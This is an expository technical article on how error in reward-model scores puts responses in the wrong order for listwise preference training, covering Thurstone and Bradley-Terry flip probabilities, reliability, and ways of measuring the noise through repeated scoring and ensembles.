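# Noise in Model-Assigned Rankings and Its Effect on Listwise Alignment Training

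## From reward scores to a ranked list for training

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model its general ability, and fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to follow instructions. Preference training then makes the model more likely to produce the answers people prefer. This stage uses comparisons between answers because relative judgments of quality are often easier to collect than expert answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues observed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

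Human comparisons are slow to gather, so developers usually train a second model to imitate them. This reward model either gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt or picks the better of two responses. A general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses can do the same job and is also called a reward model.

Scoring responses with a reward model takes little effort, so developers can use more than one pair per prompt. Listwise training ranks several responses to the same prompt by score and trains on the whole ranking. However, the scores contain error. When two scores are nearly equal, the error can decide which response ranks higher, and training then treats that order as a real preference.

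### One prompt through the pipeline

The developer first samples K responses to a prompt, such as a question about why leaves change colour in autumn. In *LiPO*, a Google DeepMind study of listwise training, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled K = 8 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model with 770 million parameters. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) used K = 4 in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. Their offline experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that contains four responses to each prompt. In their online experiments, the model being trained generated new responses during training, and a frozen reward model ranked them.

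A reward model then scores the responses in one of two ways. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a reward model discriminative if it maps a response directly to a single number, usually through a linear layer on top of a language model. A generative reward model writes its judgment as text, typically naming the better of two responses, sometimes after some reasoning.

Pairwise judgments must be converted into scores. Liu and colleagues had an 11-billion-parameter reward model compare every pair among the eight responses, then gave each response its average probability of winning. Wang and colleagues count wins instead. They also warn that a generative reward model can return different verdicts on the same pair, and that its verdicts can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To address this, they ask the model several times and take the majority, then look for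 the ranking that agrees best with all the votes, which contains no cycle even if the verdicts do.

Whatever the method, write $r_i$ for the score of response i. Say that four responses, A to D, receive these invented scores:

| Response | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score r | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The developer sorts the responses by reward score and stores the order A, B, C, D. We denote this order by τ, where τ(1) is the index of the top response and τ(K) is the index of the bottom one. Many training losses use only τ, not the scores.

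### Probability models for pairs and lists

To train on an order, one needs a formula for how probable that order is. For pairs the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2, given the prompt x, as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1)+\exp(r_2)} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

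where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores matters. In the example, A beats D with probability σ(2.5), about 0.92, while B beats C with probability σ(0.1), about 0.52. Discriminative reward models commonly learn from this same formula: training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible.

The 0.52 describes disagreement among people, assuming the scores are exactly right. Error in the scores is a separate, additional source of noise. Human readers could be almost evenly split between B and C even if the reward model scored both perfectly, and B and C could also differ clearly in quality while the reward model gives them similar scores.

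The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to a full ranking. It treats the ranking as a series of choices: pick the best response from all K, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. Each choice falls on a response with probability proportional to its exponentiated score, so

$$P(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp(r_{\tau(k)})}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(r_{\tau(j)})}.$$

With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For the four scores above, A comes first with probability 0.54, B comes next with probability 0.47, and C beats D with probability 0.82. The last factor is always 1, so the order A, B, C, D has probability 0.209. Swapping B and C gives a probability of 0.192. The two orders are therefore almost equally likely under the model that underlies the training loss, but the dataset stores only one of them.

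### The implicit reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, turns a ranking of responses into a training signal for the language model that wrote them. Its derivation starts from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the trained model $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is normally the model after fine-tuning on examples, and a larger β penalises divergence from it more heavily.

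This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

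$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for all K responses. It cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, and it cancels at every stage of the Plackett-Luce product. What remains is the implicit reward,

$$s_i = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},$$

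which a developer can compute directly from the two models. It is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less so.

Putting s in place of r gives the DPO loss for a pair, $-\log\sigma(s_w - s_l)$, with w for the preferred response and l for the other. For a list it gives the Plackett-Luce loss:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[s_{\tau(k)} - \log\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(s_{\tau(j)})\right].$$

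Search-engine researchers had used the same formula since 2008 under the name ListMLE, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so every s is zero and all K! orders are equally probable. For K = 4, the loss is then log 24, about 3.18. It approaches zero only as every gap in s between neighbours in the stored order grows without limit, including the gap between B and C. The formula does not include the scores r, so the loss does not depend on whether two neighbours' scores differed by 0.1, as B and C did, or by 1.5, as C and D did.

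### Three families of objective

Training methods differ in how much of the scored list they keep.

- **Plackett-Luce losses** take the order alone.
- **Lambda losses** break the list into pairs and weight each pair by the difference in label value times the difference in rank discount; they come from search ranking, where they serve to improve NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure that gives most credit for good results near the top, and LiPO brought them to language models.
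- **Group-based reinforcement learning** takes each response's reward relative to the rest of its list: GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, while rank-based variants first replace the rewards with values that depend on rank.

GRPO does not need to sort responses, but like the other methods it turns a scored list into relative credit. It came from work on mathematical reasoning in the DeepSeekMath paper, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In that setting, a program can check whether an answer is right. For summaries or open conversation, the rewards come from a reward model, and Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that the order of such rewards is often more reliable than their size. Their variant therefore discards the sizes and spaces the ranks evenly.

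### Listwise training in current use

Work of this kind has appeared steadily through 2026. For text, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters with the Plackett-Luce loss. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* applies DPO-style scores to comparisons from automatic verifiers, in a loop that keeps sampling new responses. *RankBuffer* (2026) has a judge model fully rank eight responses per prompt, then converts the ranking to evenly spaced rewards for GRPO. Wang and colleagues also use rankings in reinforcement learning. They report a score of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, compared with 35.8% for rewards built from the judge's token probabilities.

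Image generators can be trained the same way, with one change to the log-ratio in s. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, has no tractable probability for the finished image, so developers replace the log-ratio with a measure of how much better the trained model removes noise than the reference model does. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*, combined user feedback on images for the same caption into ranked lists and trained with a Plackett-Luce version of DPO. Their method beat pairwise DPO at image generation, image editing and matching personal taste. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, also train on lists of images but weight each image by its reward score, arguing that a loss based only on order ignores the size of the gaps between scores. For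 video, *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the Plackett-Luce loss on ranked captions.

The evidence on whether longer lists help is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that pairwise DPO, Plackett-Luce DPO and their own lambda loss all gained from lists longer than two. Wu and colleagues did not see a consistent gain from K = 4 over K = 2 under the ordinary loss in their online experiments. On the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 as an outside judge preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 23.8% of the time at K = 4 and 25.0% at K = 2. With ties added, K = 4 was higher, at 45.9% to 43.8%. Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer list requires the reward model to make finer comparisons than it can make reliably. That is plausible, but the differences are small enough that ordinary variation between training runs could also produce them.

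### Why the order can be wrong

Sorting responses by score produces a strict order even when two scores are identical, often by putting first the response that came first in the input. Sorting also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two lists of three responses, one labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both lists produce the same ranking, so an order-only loss treats them identically.

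*Beyond Pairs* (2026) makes the objection more broadly, saying that listwise methods such as LiPO "fundamentally assume total orderings". This slightly overstates what LiPO's formulas assume, since their pairwise sums include only pairs with unequal labels and so skip exact ties. In practice the exemption may matter little, because scores with many decimal places almost never tie exactly, and LiPO still treats two responses as ordered when their scores differ by only 0.001.

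*RankBuffer* observes that when a judge grades responses one at a time, the rewards within a group often cluster on a narrow scale. Scores also get closer together as lists get longer. If scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is about 1.13 for K = 2 responses, 0.69 for K = 4 and 0.41 for K = 8. The error in each score does not shrink with the gaps, so more neighbours become near-ties, pairs whose gap is small relative to the noise.

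An order is spurious when it reflects error in the scores and no real difference in quality. The error can be random or come from bias. The chance that random error reverses a given pair depends on the gap between the two responses and the size of the noise. Judge models are also biased by the length of a response and its position in the prompt, so they may rank the longer of two equally good answers first every time. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces random error but does not reduce a bias toward length.

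The symbols below recur throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | List size: the number of responses to one prompt that a reward model scores and ranks together |
| $r_i$ | Reward-model score of response i |
| $s_i$ | Implicit reward of response i: β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's |
| σ( ) | The logistic function |
| η | Noise: the standard deviation of the random error in one response's score |
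| R | Reliability: the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences, between 0 and 1 |
| ρ | Robustness radius: the share of probability that a robust loss lets an adversary move away from the observed ranking |

The original papers use different letters in these formulas. Wu and colleagues write g for the implicit reward, η for the optimiser's step size, and σ for both the logistic function and a ranking. Choi and colleagues write ρ for the rank of a response.

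## How noise in scores puts responses in the wrong order

In the 1920s, psychologists worked out a formula for how often noise reverses the order of two items judged by human observers.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained this by supposing that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions vary around a typical value. He called their standard deviation the sample's discriminal dispersion. The observer prefers whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment, which is sometimes the worse one.

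The same description fits a reward model's score:

$$r_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of response i and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error with standard deviation η, which plays the part of the dispersion. (A systematic error, such as a preference for long answers, would need a term of its own.)

Suppose response 1 is better than response 2 by a true gap $d = q_1 - q_2$. The gap between their scores is then $d + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. If the two errors are independent and both have standard deviation η, their variances add, and the difference between them has standard deviation η√2. Sorting by score puts the worse response first whenever this difference is below −d. With normally distributed errors, the flip probability is therefore

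$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\eta\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At d = 0 the order is a coin toss. When the true gap equals η, the order is wrong 24% of the time, and when it equals 3η, 1.7% of the time.

This is Case V, the simplest of the five versions of Thurstone's law. Thurstone wrote it in the opposite direction, to recover the unknown distance between two samples from the share of judgments each one won. If one sample wins 76% of its comparisons with another, the formula puts it one dispersion higher on the scale.

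Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", because it assumes that all dispersions are equal and that errors are independent. His general law drops both assumptions. If κ is the correlation between the two errors, the denominator η√2 becomes

$$\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2 - 2\kappa\,\eta_1\eta_2}.$$

When κ = 0, this is the unequal-noise version that *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) gives alongside the Bradley-Terry formula. One noisy score is enough to make a pair's order unreliable, even if the other score is exact.

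Thurstone gave reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation between the errors in two judgments. An observer in a generous mood overrates both handwriting samples, and the shared error cancels when the observer compares them. But an unusually fine sample can make the one beside it look worse, which pushes the two errors apart and causes more flips. Both effects are plausible for reward models. Two responses that share most of their text probably share much of their error, and a judge model that reads the responses together could exaggerate the contrast between them.

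*Generalized Engression Models* (2026), a statistics paper on flexible regression methods, reports a simulation of two nearly identical items whose average scores differed by 0.1, which was small compared with the noise. The better item ranked higher 53% of the time with independent errors and 91% of the time with dependent errors, although the noise in each individual item was the same in both cases. An estimate of η alone is therefore not enough to find the flip probability for two very similar responses. The formulas below assume independent errors, so they will overstate the number of flips where errors are shared.

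### The Bradley-Terry version

The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic function σ where Thurstone's law uses Φ. It also fits Thurstone's scheme, with a different kind of noise. Suppose that each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale follows a logistic distribution, so the flip probability becomes

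$$P(\text{flip}) = 1 - \sigma\!\left(\frac{d}{c}\right), \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{\pi}\,\eta \approx 0.78\,\eta.$$

The constant c gives the Gumbel errors a standard deviation of η, which makes the two formulas comparable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding independent Gumbel errors to fixed scores and sorting the results produces each order with its Plackett-Luce probability.

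The usual expression $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ sets c to 1, which assumes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28 score units. A reward model's actual noise could be much larger or smaller, so this expression gives the correct flip probability only if the noise happens to be that size.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) write in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two formulas usually give very similar fitted models in practice. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) treats that belief as folklore, at least for prediction error, and proves that the noise distribution can considerably affect how well the underlying scores can be estimated.

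The two formulas diverge when one response is much better than the other. At a true gap of 6η, normal noise reverses about one pair in 90,000 and Gumbel noise about one in 2,200. An auditor can use either formula to estimate how many near-ties are in the wrong order, but the two give very different answers about whether chance could explain an obviously bad response ranked above a good one.

### Four responses, three of them nearly equal

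In this example, four responses to one prompt have true qualities A = 2.0, B = 1.9, C = 1.8 and D = 0.0, and the noise is η = 0.5. The earlier example used scores instead of true qualities. A, B and C are almost equally good, and D is clearly worse. The table gives the flip probability for each pair.

| Pair | True gap | Normal noise | Gumbel noise, same η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 44.4% | 43.6% |
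| B and C | 0.1 | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| A and C | 0.2 | 38.9% | 37.4% |
| C and D | 1.8 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| B and D | 1.9 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| A and D | 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Expected number of inverted pairs | | 1.29 | 1.27 |

The last row is the sum of the probabilities above it. Adding them is valid even though some pairs share a response, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Nearly all of the 1.29 expected inversions come from the three pairs among A, B and C.

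Kendall's tau is a common summary of such errors. It is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. Here its expected value is 1 − 2 × 1.29/6, or about 0.57.

Under normal noise, the stored ranking is A, B, C, D only about 23% of the time, though this is still the most likely of the 24 possible orders. The top three come out fully reversed, as C, B, A, about 12% of the time. A, the true best response, ranks first in only 42% of lists.

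Multiplying the probabilities for neighbouring pairs overestimates the probability of the correct order. A scores above B with probability 0.556, and B scores above C with the same probability. The product is 31%, but both happen together only 23% of the time because both comparisons depend on B's score. An error that lowers B's score makes A more likely to rank above B, but makes B less likely to rank above C.

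### Starting from the observed gap

The flip formula requires the true gap, which nobody training a model knows. A dataset contains only the gap between scores, and using it in the formula makes the order look more certain than it is.

The reason is that an observed gap is partly a product of the noise. If one response scores far above another, it probably is better, but its error was probably also more favourable. To correct for this, one needs to know how much responses to the same prompt really vary. Suppose that their true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation ω. The reliability is then

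$$R = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + \eta^2}.$$

Given a score $r_i$, the true quality of that response has the expected value

$$m + R\,(r_i - m)$$

and variance $R\eta^2$. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it moves every score toward the mean. With R = 0.8, a response that scored 1 point above average was on average only 0.8 points better than average.

For two responses with an observed gap d, the mean m cancels. The true gap has expected value Rd and variance $2R\eta^2$. The observed order is right when the true gap is positive, so

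$$P(\text{order is right} \mid \text{observed gap } d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Rd}{\eta\sqrt{2R}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{R}\,d}{\eta\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The only change from the earlier formula is the factor √R. The table shows its effect on the chance that the order is wrong.

| Size of gap | If it is the true gap | If observed, R = 0.8 | If observed, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2η | 44% | 45% | 46% |
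| 1η | 24% | 26% | 31% |
| 2η | 8% | 10% | 16% |
| 3η | 1.7% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

The correction makes little difference for near-ties, where the chance of a wrong order is close to one half with or without it. It matters most for pairs with an observed gap large enough that their order seems reliable. With R = 0.5, pairs with an observed gap of 3η are in the wrong order about four times as often as the uncorrected formula predicts.

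R has to be the reliability of scores among responses to the same prompt. Responses to some prompts score higher overall than responses to others, and computing R over the whole dataset would count those differences as true variation. These differences never affect the order within a list, so R would be too high.

Accuracy rises with the observed gap in real reward models. *WildReward* (2026) tested a reward model, trained on people's everyday interactions with chatbots, on pairs from the benchmark RM-Bench. About half of the pairs had scores that differed by more than 0.2, and the model ordered 87% of those correctly. The researchers also fitted a two-parameter logistic curve to half of the data. On the other half, the confidence it predicted differed from actual accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on average. These results support using the gap to judge how much to trust an order.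 They are weaker evidence for the noise model itself, because the benchmark counts errors of every kind, including biases that would recur if the reward model scored the pair again.

### The expected share of wrong pairs in a list

To get from single pairs to whole lists, consider two responses drawn at random for one prompt. Their true gap has variance 2ω². Their observed gap has variance 2(ω² + η²) and correlation √R with the true gap. The observed order is wrong when the two gaps have opposite signs.

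The chance of that has a simple geometric form. Two standard normal variables with correlation √R can be pictured as the shadows of one random point in the plane, cast on two lines that meet at an angle of arccos(√R). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Its shadows have opposite signs when it lies in one of two wedges, each with that same angle. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle gives

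$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \frac{\arccos\sqrt{R}}{\pi} = \frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R}}{\pi}.$$

Researchers in several fields have derived this result. Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, obtained it for people taking a test, by integrating Thurstone's formula over all possible gaps. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, had found an equivalent expression, with the ratio ω/η in place of R, while studying how noise affects rankings of genes. In terms of Kendall's tau, the expected value is (2/π)·arcsin(√R), as follows from a classical result that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, restate. (Zuk and colleagues use a version of tau that runs from 0 to 1 and is simply the share of pairs in the right order, so their values are not comparable with the standard ones.)

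| Reliability R | Expected share of inverted pairs | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 32% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 7% | 0.86 |

These shares are higher than one might expect from the reliabilities. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) gives 0.7 as the usual threshold for an acceptable scale. A reward model with that reliability would put 18% of pairs in the wrong order. The share also falls slowly as noise is reduced near the top of the range, where it is roughly √(1 − R)/π. Reducing it from 10% to 5% means raising R from 0.90 to about 0.976, which requires cutting the noise variance by a factor of more than four.

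The formula assumes that true quality is normally distributed, and it can underestimate inversions when that assumption fails, as in the four-response example. The true qualities in that example have a sample variance of 0.91 and the noise variance is 0.25, so the reliability R is about 0.78. The formula then predicts that 15% of pairs will be inverted, but the actual figure is 1.29 out of 6, or 21%. Most of the variance comes from D, which makes the scores look reliable overall but doesn't help separate A, B and C. Among those three alone, R is only about 0.04.

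Real scores seem to be skewed in the same direction, though less strongly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model to score 8,192 responses to each of their test prompts, and examined the score distributions for four prompts. All four had a longer tail of poor responses than of good ones, and the skew was strongest for a prompt about motivational story topics. Four prompts is a small sample, and the scores themselves contain error. But if the pattern is common, a single value of R will tend to make the ordering among good responses look better than it is.

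### What changes when the list gets longer

The expected share of inverted pairs does not depend on the list length K, because any two responses are random draws from the same distribution whether the list has 2 responses or 16. List length does change the number of pairs, how much the share varies from list to list, and the average gap between neighbours, which shrinks to 0.24 standard deviations of true quality by K = 16. The figures below are for R = 0.8.

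| K | Pairs | Expected inversions | Standard deviation of Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 28 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 120 | 17.7 | 0.10 |

The last column comes from a formula for the variance of tau that Xu and colleagues also give. A single pair is either in the right order or the wrong one, but a list of 16 is almost always partly in the right order, with a tau close to the expected 0.70.

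A completely correct order quickly becomes rare as lists get longer. For a list whose true qualities lie exactly at the average positions for a normal sample, again with R = 0.8, the chance of a correct order is at most 58% for K = 4 and 9% for K = 8. These limits are the products of the chances of ordering each neighbouring pair correctly, and they are upper limits for the same reason as with A, B and C. A model trained with a loss that treats the full ranking as one correct observation therefore learns from a target that usually contains an error, even when the reward model is fairly reliable.

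Wu and colleagues suspect that longer lists require finer comparisons than a reward model can make. They are right about responses ranked next to each other, but it does not follow that a larger fraction of all pairs is wrong. Whether longer lists carry more harmful noise therefore depends on how much weight the loss gives to neighbouring responses compared with distant ones. The calculation assumes that η stays the same as K grows, which is reasonable for a reward model that scores each response separately. A judge that ranks sixteen answers in one prompt may well become less accurate.

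Errors are also more likely in the middle of the list, where neighboring scores are closer together. In a normal sample of eight, the average gap between first and second place is 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 between fourth and fifth. Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, studied this effect in rankings of institutions and genes. When they ranked universities by the number of papers published in *Nature*, one year of data was enough to be fairly sure of first place, while many of the lower ranks remained uncertain even with fifteen years. They also proved that, for normally distributed quality, the number of places one can trust from the top down grows more slowly than roughly the fourth root of the number of observations per item, so doubling the number of trusted places takes about sixteen times as much data. The theorem concerns very long lists,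 so it is only a rough guide for K = 8.

Zuk and colleagues found that the set of top-ranked items is much more sensitive to noise than Kendall's tau is. This is consistent with Hall and Miller's result, because the best item can be easier to place than one in the middle even though identifying exactly which items belong at the top is harder than ordering a typical pair. Baker calculated that a test needs a reliability of about 0.9 to identify at least 80% of the people who truly belong in the top few percent. In the four-response example, an expected tau of 0.57 goes with a 58% chance that the top-ranked response is not the best one. Where quality is skewed toward low scores, as in the prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the good responses are closest together in quality, so the top responses are not as easy to place as they are in a normal sample.

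### A test with 300,000 noisy labels

Aouad and colleagues also measured how many preference labels change when the labelling is random. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and divided them into 300 separate pairs per prompt. They scored every response with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and treated the scores as the true quality, so they knew the correct label for each pair. They then drew a second label for each pair at random, preferring the first response with the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Of these 300,000 random labels, 33.6% differed from the correct ones.

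The same share would result if every pair had a gap of 0.68. Under the normal formula, that share corresponds to a reliability of about 0.24. Most randomly chosen pairs must therefore have been close on this reward model's scale, relative to the noise the Bradley-Terry formula adds.

The test treats the scores as exact and adds noise to imitate disagreement among people, so the figure does not estimate how often reward models make mistakes. The amount of noise depends entirely on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would leave the correct order unchanged but reduce the number of flipped labels. Sorting responses directly by score, as listwise methods do, adds no such noise, so the only error is the reward model's own.

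The researchers then trained smaller reward models on both sets of labels, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected responses with these models and used the large model to measure the quality of the selection. With correct labels, the best quality achieved rose in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a third of the labels flipped, the same curve still fitted well, though less closely. For selection with the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the share of variance it explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed before the noise averages out.

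That is a reasonable expectation for flips that are independent and most frequent in close pairs, because they favour no particular kind of response and become rarer as the true gap grows. But the fit describes only the shape of the curve, so it would not reveal whether a model trained on noisy labels followed the same curve at a lower level of quality.

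## Measuring the noise in a model's rankings

The flip-probability formulas require the noise η and the reliability R. Reward models don't come with either value, so an auditor has to estimate both. The test that takes the least effort is to score the same responses again and see what changes, which requires no labels or training.

### Repeated scoring

A judge model usually samples its text at random, so it can give the same response 7.5 on one run and 6.0 on the next. To measure this variation, an auditor can take a few hundred prompts, score every response several times in separate calls, and compute the variance of each response's scores. The average of these variances estimates η², the noise variance of a single score. Averaging m scores per response reduces it to η²/m.

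The repeated scores also show how often the order changes. If noise reverses a pair with probability p on each run, two independent runs disagree about the order with probability 2p(1 − p), so a pair that changes order between runs 18% of the time has p = 10%. It is best to estimate p separately for small and large score gaps, because pooling pairs with different noise levels underestimates the average p. For example, if half of the pairs never flip and the other half are coin tosses, two runs disagree on 25% of pairs. The formula then gives p of about 15%, but the true average is 25%.

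Exact ties need their own count, because many judges use only a few distinct scores. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes a critique of a single response and then scores it from 0 to 10. When they tested the 32-billion-parameter version on labelled pairs from several benchmarks, the average tie rate fell from 8.2% with one score per response to 2.3% when they averaged two scores and 0.47% when they averaged eight. The last two rows of the table come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one set of pairs with human votes and another with answers that a program can check.

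| Benchmark | Ties, one score | Ties, eight scores | Accuracy, one score | Accuracy, eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 0.28% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 0.3% | 74.6% | 77.7% |
| RewardBench | 5.0% | 0.13% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| PPE, human votes | 11.3% | 0.89% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 10.4% | 0.73% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

Ties fell partly because an average of eight scores can take many more values than a single score, so even two equally good responses will rarely get the same average. Song and colleagues suggest that the few remaining ties are ambiguous pairs. Some probably are, but averaging must also have broken ties between many other ambiguous pairs by chance. A tie rate near zero is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell responses apart.

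On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 5.2 points. A tie earns half credit, and breaking every tie correctly would have added only 2.4 points. At least 2.8 points must therefore come from pairs that a single score had put in the wrong order, so sampling noise had reversed at least about 3% of the pairs. On the human votes, accuracy rose by only 1.8 points, so most of the judge's disagreement with those voters has some other cause, such as a consistent difference in preferences or disagreement among the voters themselves.

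The benefit also depends on the judge. On RewardBench and PPE, eight scores gave IRPM an average gain of 4.2 points, while another judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, gained 2.2 points from 32. An auditor should therefore measure η for the judge in use rather than borrow another judge's figure.

A judge that compares two responses directly should also see them in varying order. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, put some pairs to a language model eleven times and randomised the order each time. This turns a preference for whichever response comes first into random variation, which averaging can reduce. Eleven votes still leave a lot of doubt about close pairs, because a judge with no preference would split 7 to 4 or wider 55% of the time.

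Scoring the same input repeatedly doesn't help measure noise in a discriminative reward model, because the model normally returns the same number each time. The estimated noise would be zero, even though the score still contains whatever errors the model learned in training.

### Ensembles

A reward model's scores depend partly on chance, such as which comparisons it was trained on and its random starting weights. To measure this effect, developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and check how much their scores for the same response differ.

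Noise in an ensemble's rankings is better measured by the variance of the score difference between two responses than by the variance of raw scores. If one model scores every response two points higher than another, their raw scores differ but their rankings are identical. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, computed both variances for ten reward models on the four parts of RewardBench, where scores ran from 1 to 20.

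| Part of RewardBench | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the score difference | Median variance of the score difference | Implied correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last column is calculated from the two means, assuming that both responses in a pair have equally noisy scores. If the errors were independent, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single score. It is much smaller, so most of the variation between members is shared by both responses and cancels when they are compared. The correlation κ in Thurstone's general law represents this shared variation. For the reasoning pairs, η would be about 2.2 points if estimated from the raw variance, but the noise that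 affects the order is only about 0.2 points.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the members' preferences are much more consistent on reasoning than elsewhere. That is likely, but the variance alone does not establish it. The variance would also be low if every member gave the two responses almost the same score, and then even a little noise could reverse their order. Some members can also spread their scores more widely than others, which adds variance to the score difference without changing any order. It is useful to record two more numbers for each pair: the average score difference divided by its standard deviation across members, and the share of members that prefer each response.

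The variances in the table probably underestimate the variation that full retraining would produce. The ten reward models in this study were linear layers on top of a single frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. They could differ only in how they converted the same internal representation into a score, so all ten shared any error in that representation.

Formenti and colleagues built a more varied ensemble. They trained five complete models, each on about 10,000 comparisons from its own set of prompts, although all five started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They then measured disagreement on 37,614 new pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, each model estimated the probability that the first response was better, and disagreement was the variance of the five estimates. This variance is on a different scale from the RewardBench figures.

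| Percentile of pairs | Variance | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.0006 | 2 |
| 50th | 0.0029 | 5 |
| 75th | 0.0090 | 9 |
| 90th | 0.0187 | 14 |
| 99th | 0.0447 | 21 |

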